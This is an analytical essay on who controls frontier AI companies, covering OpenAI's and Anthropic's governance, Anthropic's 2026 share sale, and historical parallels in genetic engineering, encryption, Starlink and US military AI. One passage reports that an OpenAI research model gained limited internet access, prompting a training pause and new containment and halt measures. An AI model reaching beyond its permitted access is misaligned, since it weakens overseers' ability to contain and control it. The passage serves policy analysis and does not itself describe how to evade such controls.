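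The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not make the staff work for anyone else or make investors keep paying, so its decision was reversed without a court ruling. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper which argues that the directors harmed both the investors and the mission they were supposed to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. The argument is persuasive about the result but less so as a case against having such a board, since directors who had prepared the staff and investors for their decision might have fared better.

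In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Because OpenAI made this commitment to a state official, it should be harder to drop than an ordinary company policy.

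Normally, Altman or someone he names decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the decision stands unless the committee steps in. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with no vote on the company's. The paper in Fortune still argues that the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023.

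### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how directors' duties differ in a public benefit corporation. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

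Public benefit corporation status permits directors to put safety before profit but does little to make them do so. Directors decide for themselves how to measure the public benefit, and under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance that benefit against profit. People harmed by a model would need a different legal claim. Earlier cases also offer little guidance, because the public benefit corporations that went public before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and sell nothing comparable.

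### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
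| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which new share issues cannot dilute, so they can fill those three seats whatever the other shareholders want. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the Class A holders' vote, and it lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark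 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The trust therefore formally has the upper hand on the board, but its actual influence is less certain. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can affect a decision about a model mainly by choosing directors who will decide well. They choose their own successors, but the founders helped to pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

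Even the trust's majority on the board has depended on filling all four of its seats. In early October 2026 one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). He would therefore have decided a vote that split along those lines.

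Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be well placed to resist a reckless chief executive, but they would need other people to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

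Venture investors have little formal say in these decisions. Before the sale, holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. Under the new charter, shareholders fill that seat in the general vote, which the founders control.

### The November 2026 share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering on record. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had raised $93.5 billion and a private sale to seven technology companies had raised another $26.0 billion. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

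Ord's figure for the cost of the Manhattan Project comes to roughly $40 billion at today's prices. Anthropic raised nearly three times that amount in a single share sale. The Manhattan Project was still larger relative to the economy of its time, at roughly 0.8% of a year's US output compared with less than 0.4% for the share sale. Congress funded the bomb knowing almost nothing about it, whereas Anthropic had to publish its finances, contracts and risks before it could sell shares to the public.

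Shareholders got this information without the power to act on it. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares, in a filing Lichtenberg quotes, that their votes would usually not affect the result. Shareholders can sell their shares, which may lower the price and make it harder for the company to raise money later, but the company now has a great deal of cash.

Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The hypothetical $500 million fund could have met its whole target with less than 0.1% of the company. Returns on this scale help explain why investors accept so few votes.

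Suppliers have another kind of influence. All seven private buyers, among them Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, received non-voting shares, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, describes contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

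Those contracts affect whether Anthropic could afford to stop. It has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Mowshowitz explains that its reported loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year came from revaluing convertible notes as the share price rose, and that the company took in more cash than it spent. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) treats the loss as a sign of heavy spending. With $131 billion in hand before the sale and $117 billion from it, Anthropic could pay the coming year's bills several times over. It could probably afford to pause training new models for some months, particularly if it kept selling the existing ones. Pausing for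 several years would be much harder, because it would still have to pay for computing while rivals released better models.

Anthropic's statements about slowing down are hard to reconcile. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz complains that it mentioned such risks only briefly and treated keeping AI under human control as a fairly ordinary problem. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow the most advanced work unless the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. But when trading opened, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe.

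Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company has committed to do. The pace of work is also a reason for doubt. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

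### A pause and three dismissals

OpenAI used its own checks that autumn. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

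The pause is good evidence that a leading company can interrupt very expensive work for safety, even with competitors close behind. But it lasted only eleven days, and a visible failure of containment is an easy case, because a model that escapes its limits threatens the company as well as everyone else. Stopping is harder when the danger is uncertain and the model is about to earn money.

On 9 October, eight days after the pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak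 recalled being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could help a rival or a thief, and researchers can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. Without the investigation's evidence, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. But management wrote those rules and chose the penalty, and the employees it dismissed had been in contact with an outside evaluator. An evaluator like METR depends on employees to explain what it is looking at. If they fear being fired for speaking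 frankly, the evaluator will learn less, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

The scientists whom Groves fired for signing Szilard's petition had no lawful way to tell the public about the bomb, whereas the OpenAI researchers could dispute their employer's account in the press within weeks. Journalists and officials then knew to ask questions, though they had no authority over the decision.

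## Genetic engineering, encryption and satellite internet as tests of control over private technology

Governments have often wanted more say over a private technology than the law gave them. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that they always get it eventually if the technology is dual-use and changes the balance of power between states. Grogan's examples include nuclear energy, the internet, space launch and cryptography. Genetic engineering, encryption and satellite internet are better tests of this claim than the atomic bomb, which the US government owned from the start. The government funded much of the early research in genetic engineering, tried to regulate encryption, and bought satellite internet service.

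### Genetic engineering and the NIH guidelines

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two Californian scientists, worked out how to cut a gene from one organism and splice it into a bacterium, which could then make the protein that the gene encodes. Biologists called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium cause a new disease, and in 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that the precautions for each experiment match its estimated risk, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

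The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. A local committee and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment before it began. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, but said only that it expected other laboratories to adopt them.

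The penalty for breaking the NIH's rules was loss of funding. If a university took NIH money for any recombinant DNA work, all its other recombinant DNA projects had to comply, including those a company paid for. A company with its own laboratory and no NIH grant did not have to comply.

Congress considered closing this gap. A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no existing law or combination of laws clearly covered all the research. Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced twelve bills, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH director Fredrickson's own account. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one approach was to ban the work pending a risk assessment. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a floor vote in either chamber. A few places passed their own rules. Berkeley, California, required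 private laboratories to follow the guidelines, and Maryland and New York passed statewide laws.

### Genentech and the race for insulin

Boyer and Bob Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in 1976 with $1,000 of their own. Swanson's former employer, the venture firm Kleiner & Perkins, added $100,000. Kleiner and Perkins both joined the board, according to Kleiner Perkins' *Genentech*. Genentech had no laboratory at first, so it paid for research at Boyer's university, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles.

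The City of Hope scientists had also asked NIH to fund their first project, making a simple human hormone in bacteria. NIH turned them down because it saw too little practical use in the work, according to Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). Genentech's investors paid for it instead, and the team succeeded in August 1977. A year later Genentech used the same approach to make human insulin, ahead of better-known groups at Harvard and UCSF.

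The guidelines slowed those rivals more than they slowed Genentech. The Harvard and UCSF groups wanted to copy natural human genes, which required P4 containment, and almost no American laboratory that met the standard would admit them. A UCSF researcher went to France, where the rules were slightly looser. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he remembers flying over with a whole laboratory in a kit, showering on the way in and out, and working there for a month. The experiment failed because the samples were contaminated.

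Genentech's scientists built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying a human one. Stern reports that the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so the company could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco with minimal precautions. Private ownership alone does not explain why Genentech won. A university team could also have chosen the synthetic method, and the Harvard group had to follow the rules even though a start-up called Biogen had paid for its trip. Stern also credits Genentech's focus on one product, whereas the university laboratories had students to train and wider scientific questions to answer.

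NIH could not always tell what its own grantees were doing either. In January 1977 the UCSF group put a rat insulin gene into bacteria using a DNA carrier that NIH's advisory committee had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory's director stopped the work when he learned of the breach, and someone contacted NIH informally, but the group made no official report. It repeated the experiment with a certified carrier and published those results. The journal *Science* revealed the breach about six months later.

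### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Most companies said they would comply with the guidelines. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory body on technology, gives several reasons. If an engineered organism hurt someone, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, and a company that had ignored them would almost certainly lose a negligence case. Companies also wanted to avoid a federal law. Compliance was also cheap. Drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure, and firms that had followed the public debate could design their plants to meet the guidelines from the start.

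As a small reward, the Commerce Department also began in January 1977 to speed up patent applications, by as much as six months, for inventors who certified that they followed the guidelines. *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains why the department did not insist on full compliance. The guidelines required researchers to describe their experiments to NIH beforehand, and the law did not adequately prevent NIH from disclosing those descriptions. Patent offices might then treat an invention as already published, and in most foreign countries the inventor would lose the right to a patent. The department therefore let companies withhold information if disclosing it would make them lose their patents or trade secrets.

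This exemption was also the scheme's main weakness. NIH added a voluntary procedure for companies in 1980, but a company could withdraw its documents if officials decided that the public had a right to see them. Some members of NIH's advisory committee refused to attend the closed sessions that discussed trade secrets, so those sessions went without their expertise. The committee considered industrial production for more than a year before it gained an expert in fermentation, the process that factories would use. A company's own safety committee judged whether its plant met the standard, and NIH had no penalty to impose if it found a violation.

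Patricia King, a lawyer on the advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve projects that it had no power to stop. In May 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory rules for everyone, but the health secretary chose to keep compliance voluntary. NIH did not want to be a regulator. Its job was to promote medical research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the nuclear industry it was supposed to regulate.

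The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had broken the rules, but this is mildly reassuring at best because there was so little monitoring. The arrangement probably held up mainly because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. By November 1980, researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. Nobody found out whether a company would have given up a profitable product because a committee with no legal power over the company considered the product too dangerous.

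Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because NIH could change them as the science advanced. But the first version, which needed revision within six months, stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while lawsuits, hearings and departmental reviews went on. The link between compliance and funding has lasted much longer. *Guide to NIH Guidelines* (2018), written for researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, still describes compliance as mandatory for any institution that receives NIH money for such work.

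The government had firmer control over what companies sold. Genentech needed no federal permission to make insulin in a warehouse, but its partner, the drug company Eli Lilly, needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell it. Officials could wait for drugs to reach them because a company that wants to sell one has to apply for approval. A sales approval requirement doesn't help with an organism that escapes from a laboratory, or with someone who doesn't intend to sell anything.

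### The attempt to keep strong encryption under control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious work on it, and in the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford University, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. Three scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon produced a practical system on related principles, now called RSA. British government mathematicians had discovered much the same things a few years earlier, and although their employer kept the work secret until 1997, the academics found the methods independently.

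Congress had never made cryptographic information secret from the moment of its creation, as it had nuclear weapons data, so officials had to rely on narrower laws. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its conferences on cryptography might violate arms export rules. Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' papers himself to spare them the risk. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from a professor in Wisconsin and the other from the Seattle inventors of a voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and officials withdrew them within the year. The NSA then settled for asking academics to submit papers voluntarily before publication.

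Export rules lasted longer. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, so a computer that tries a billion keys a second can go through them all in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, and the same search would take about 10²² years. Adding those 88 bits costs the user almost nothing. American companies complained that they had to sell foreigners a product with a known weakness while foreign rivals did not.

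Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him under US export rules for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules had also become hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP later printed its code as a book, shipped it to Europe legally, and scanned it back into a computer.

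The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The NSA designed the cipher, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Private buyers could choose other products, but the government hoped that its own large orders would make the chip standard. Few customers, particularly outside the United States, wanted encryption that officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data that identified the key to investigators and still use the cipher. The government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

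Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish a cipher without a licence. A federal trial judge ruled that source code is constitutionally protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case, but before it did, the government changed its rules in January 2000 to let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. The dispute never produced a final ruling on the export rules. Another appeals court also held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

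The court cases helped end government control of encryption, but the government would probably have lost control anyway. Once someone had published a good encryption method, a competent programmer anywhere could write a working version, and everyone else could copy it for free. Export rules applied to American sellers, who were the most willing to obey them. The controls still delayed the spread of strong encryption, since weak keys remained common in commercial software through the 1990s. The NSA may well have considered a twenty-year delay worthwhile.

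Governments kept other ways to read messages, such as breaking into devices or demanding records from companies. According to Kris, telephone and internet companies cooperated more closely with US surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, then pulled back after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Some adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading its customers' messages. A court order to such a company may produce account details but not the messages.

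### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is much harder to copy than a cipher. It had more than 9,000 satellites in orbit by early 2026. Customers need a small dish, which works only if SpaceX lets it connect. The company can switch service on or off by area and block individual dishes.

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help on Twitter, and SpaceX turned on Starlink over Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it to pass orders, direct artillery and fly drones. SpaceX, Western governments and private donors shared the cost, and for more than a year the Pentagon had no direct contract governing how the service could be used.

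SpaceX made some military decisions itself. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected the account. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut around Kherson in September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance, and that troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

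Musk's refusal to extend satellite internet service over Crimea is defensible. He feared a nuclear response, and a private company arguably should not extend its service for an attack that no government has asked it to support. But a wrong decision could have led to Ukrainian deaths, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could hold him responsible for it. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, was among those who objected to Musk having such power.

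The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had begun buying Starlink service for Ukraine, though it kept most of the terms secret. SpaceX had also created a separate military service, Starshield. According to Isaacson, this arrangement let the US government decide how the equipment it paid for could be used. Musk thus lost control over some decisions, but many of Ukraine's dishes stayed on ordinary commercial service, and Poland paid for a large share of them.

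The contracts also gave Ukraine little control. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Whether or not the threat was real, Ukraine had to worry that either the US government or SpaceX could cut off the service.

Ukraine and SpaceX were cooperating closely by early 2026. Russian forces had obtained Starlink dishes through middlemen and were fitting some to attack drones. In February SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved dishes and blocked the others, which disrupted Russian communications at the front. This helped Ukraine, but it depended on the same SpaceX control over access that had worried Ukrainian commanders in 2022. In April Kris still described Starlink as essential to Ukrainian military command.

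Kris traces much of this power to a shift from selling armed forces equipment to selling them continuous services. A manufacturer has little say over where an army drives a tank after delivery, but a company that supplies a continuous service takes part in every operation that uses it, so it has a reason to care about the operation and a means of stopping it. Kris suggests that governments should require several suppliers in major programmes and pay for alternatives where one company dominates. This is good advice, but it is expensive to follow for satellites, because a rival has to build and launch thousands of them before it can match the service.

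### Do states always end up in control?

| Technology | Government's main role | How easily others could copy it | What gave officials control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Funder of research | Trained biologists could repeat published methods | Grant conditions, and approval of drugs before sale |
| Encryption | Regulator of exports | Anyone with a computer could copy a program | Very little after publication |
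| Starlink | Customer | Only an organisation with rockets and billions of dollars could build a rival | Contracts, as far as SpaceX agreed to them |

A technology that is easy to copy is hard to regulate because there are too many people to watch, but its customers can switch suppliers or make their own. If only one or two companies can make it, regulators have fewer companies to deal with, but customers depend on them. The US government had far more power over SpaceX than Ukraine did because it could license the company's launches and radio frequencies, even though Ukraine's need was greater.

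Grogan's claim is weak if it means that governments end up controlling who can use a technology. They lost that control over encryption, and Grogan's own summary ends with the technology spreading "beyond regulatory reach". Grogan also writes that officials made "mandatory key escrow demands", but the Clipper chip, the best-known key escrow scheme, was voluntary for private buyers. Congress considered a dozen bills on genetic engineering and passed none, and NIH loosened its guidelines as fear subsided.

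The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to military and intelligence uses, which Grogan mostly has in mind. Governments do decide which ciphers their own agencies use and which suppliers may handle secrets, but they still have to deal with other people's encryption. Starlink doesn't fit even this narrower claim well, because in 2022 SpaceX decided where Ukraine's army could use it during the war. The Pentagon later bought some of that control, but Ukraine, whose survival was at stake, remained only a customer.

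AI could resemble either satellite internet or encryption. A company that keeps its model weights secret and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer, as SpaceX can. Once a developer publishes the weights, officials face much the same problem as they did with PGP, although running a large model still takes expensive computers. Grogan acknowledges that published weights can spread around the world within hours, but argues that this also helps governments, since no supplier can take back a model that an army already holds.

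## Why governments trade expertise against control

Ukraine's army needed SpaceX because nobody else could supply the same service, so it could not tell the company what to do. *Competence versus control*, a 2020 article by the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, treats this as a general problem of government. Governments do most of their work through intermediaries such as contractors. Abbott and colleagues think the power of these intermediaries is a deeper problem than the one the usual theory emphasizes, which is that they know more than the government does and can hide what they are doing. An intermediary with rare skills has leverage even if the government can see everything it does, because the government would lose so much if the intermediary left. Tight supervision reduces this leverage, but it also limits the skills that made the intermediary worth hiring. If this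 is right, letting officials see more of a company's work will not by itself give them authority over the company.

Johansen and Kruck (2025) apply the idea to weapons in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. They claim that the more tightly a government controls outside experts, the less of their expertise it gets, and they call this the competence–control trade-off. They use "control" to mean preventing poor effort and preventing a technology from being developed or used in ways the state does not want, including its spread to rivals.

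### Four modes of control

A government can command companies or persuade them, and it can build its own capacity or write rules for others. These two choices give four modes of control. In collaborative capacity-building, the government and companies pool their resources, and the companies go along with officials because they want the partnership to continue. Soft regulation leaves the work to companies under voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts, with little or no enforcement. In centralised capacity-building, the government develops enough expertise of its own to manage without the companies. Hard regulation also leaves the work to companies but binds them with detailed rules, inspections and penalties.

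Johansen and Kruck predict the mode from two pressures.

| | Moderate rivalry between states | Strong rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralised capacity-building |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

Rivalry makes officials more willing to spend money and to command companies rather than persuade them, particularly if a company wants to sell to the rival. When technology changes rapidly and most of the change comes from companies, civil servants fall behind, joint planning takes too long, and the government has little to offer firms that already have commercial reasons to innovate. Officials then write rules instead of building their own capacity. When both pressures are strong, officials want to command the companies but can't replace them, so they regulate them strictly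 and accept some loss of expertise.

Johansen and Kruck do not expect any of the four modes to last. Under each one, officials give up something they want, so they grow dissatisfied and reform the system in another direction. Older theories predicted that governments would settle on one approach, whether state laboratories, a lightly regulated market or whatever they had done before.

### American autonomous weapons since the 1990s

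Johansen and Kruck test their theory on US autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. They judge rivalry partly by comparing US and Chinese military spending, and technological change partly by the number of AI patents and the computing power used to train AI models. They also look at how officials described China and the technology at the time. The table gives their figures.

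| Period | US military spending as a multiple of China's | AI patents worldwide | Computing power used in training | Mode they identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 13 | Growth began late in the decade | No figure | Collaborative capacity-building |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | About 7 in 2010 | Yearly average almost tripled from 2000 to 2010 | Doubled every 18–24 months | Soft regulation |
| Mid to late 2010s | 3.7 in 2015 | Level, with a dip around 2016 | Grew in line with Moore's law | Centralised capacity-building |
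| Early 2020s | Little changed since 2015 | Up 62.7% from 2021 to 2022 | Doubled every 3.4 months | Hard regulation |

In the 1990s the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) led military AI in partnership with universities and companies. Its Strategic Computing Initiative had spent heavily on public and private research since 1983, but it ended in 1993 without producing the general machine intelligence it had aimed for. The Pentagon also abandoned the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon meant to circle over an area and find its own targets. These failures raised doubts about whether partnership worked.

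DARPA helped to create the commercial driverless-vehicle industry through three contests, the Grand Challenges, held between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first, but five finished the second a year later. Within a few years, car makers and software companies dominated the industry. DARPA had got the technology it wanted, but the Pentagon no longer led its development.

The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was a more expensive disappointment. It was meant to produce teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles linked by a network. The Army treated Boeing, the main contractor, more as a partner than as a supplier, and restructured the programme several times before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. In an evaluation, the research organisation RAND blamed poor management and requirements that assumed "significant leaps in technology". Congress's auditors warned that such a close relationship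 with a contractor made oversight difficult, especially when the government had fewer skilled staff. The Pentagon also gave up on a joint programme for uncrewed combat aircraft.

By the mid-2010s, officials worried that China was catching up. The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, announced in 2014, aimed to preserve American superiority through new technology, and most of the extra research money went to the military's own research agencies. In 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work across the department, speed up adoption and train staff. But the military struggled to compete with companies for talent, and critics found the mandates of the new AI bodies unclear or too narrow. The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022. Meanwhile, the Navy kept changing its requirements for a combat drone that could fly from aircraft carriers,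 and ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft. The changes annoyed Congress and suppliers who had already invested in the combat drone.

In the early 2020s the US government increased both its spending on AI contractors and its restrictions on them. It banned the export of advanced AI chips to China despite objections from American producers, and stopped federal agencies from buying drones made in "adversary" countries. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, drew up a list of approved drones so that the military could buy them quickly without skipping safety and security checks.

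### How the Defense Innovation Unit attracted companies

At Stanford University in 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the Defense Innovation Unit and promised contracts within months instead of years. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the unit did this with "other transactions", agreements that most ordinary purchasing rules do not cover. The government and the company can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data and inventions. A law passed for 2016 also let a company with a successful prototype go into production without competing again.

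The Pentagon offered these terms because it had little bargaining power. It is the only American buyer of aircraft carriers, but in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer", as Lauren Dailey, one of the unit's purchasing specialists, put it. Other transactions grew from about 1,700 awards across the department in 2019 to 7,400 agreements worth $18 billion in 2024. These agreements were meant to attract outside expertise, but they also made it harder for the government to see what it was buying. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production.

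### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven with Google, Palantir and other companies to build software that could pick out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and the company did not renew its contract. Google could afford to leave because most of its income came from advertising.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Palantir, Anduril and Amazon's cloud business were among the companies that carried on the work on Maven. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the military has since used the technology to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Maven is now a permanent programme, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on its main software system through 2029, almost three times the original budget. In 2025 Google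 dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons, and in spring 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Google's employees kept their company out of Project Maven for some years but did not stop the project. Johansen and Kruck mostly treat private experts as a single group, but the Maven case suggests that this hides an important difference between depending on an industry and depending on one company. The Pentagon depended on the software industry, but it did not depend on Google as Ukraine depended on SpaceX.

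Google's executives saw opportunities in defence work, but its engineers objected. The company faced a similar trade-off between expertise and control, because it needed skilled people who could leave if it ignored them. OpenAI's directors had the same problem when they dismissed Sam Altman.

### Did technological change slow down in the 2010s?

Johansen and Kruck's argument depends on technological change having slowed in the mid to late 2010s. Rivalry with China was already strong by then. If technological change was also strong, their table predicts hard regulation rather than the centralised capacity-building they identify.

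Their own source on computing power contradicts them. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, found that the computing power used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 until the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Johansen and Kruck apply this figure to the early 2020s instead. One of the largest models released in 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the leading model of 2012. If computing power had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, the increase over those eight years would have been only

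2⁸ᐟ² = 16 times.

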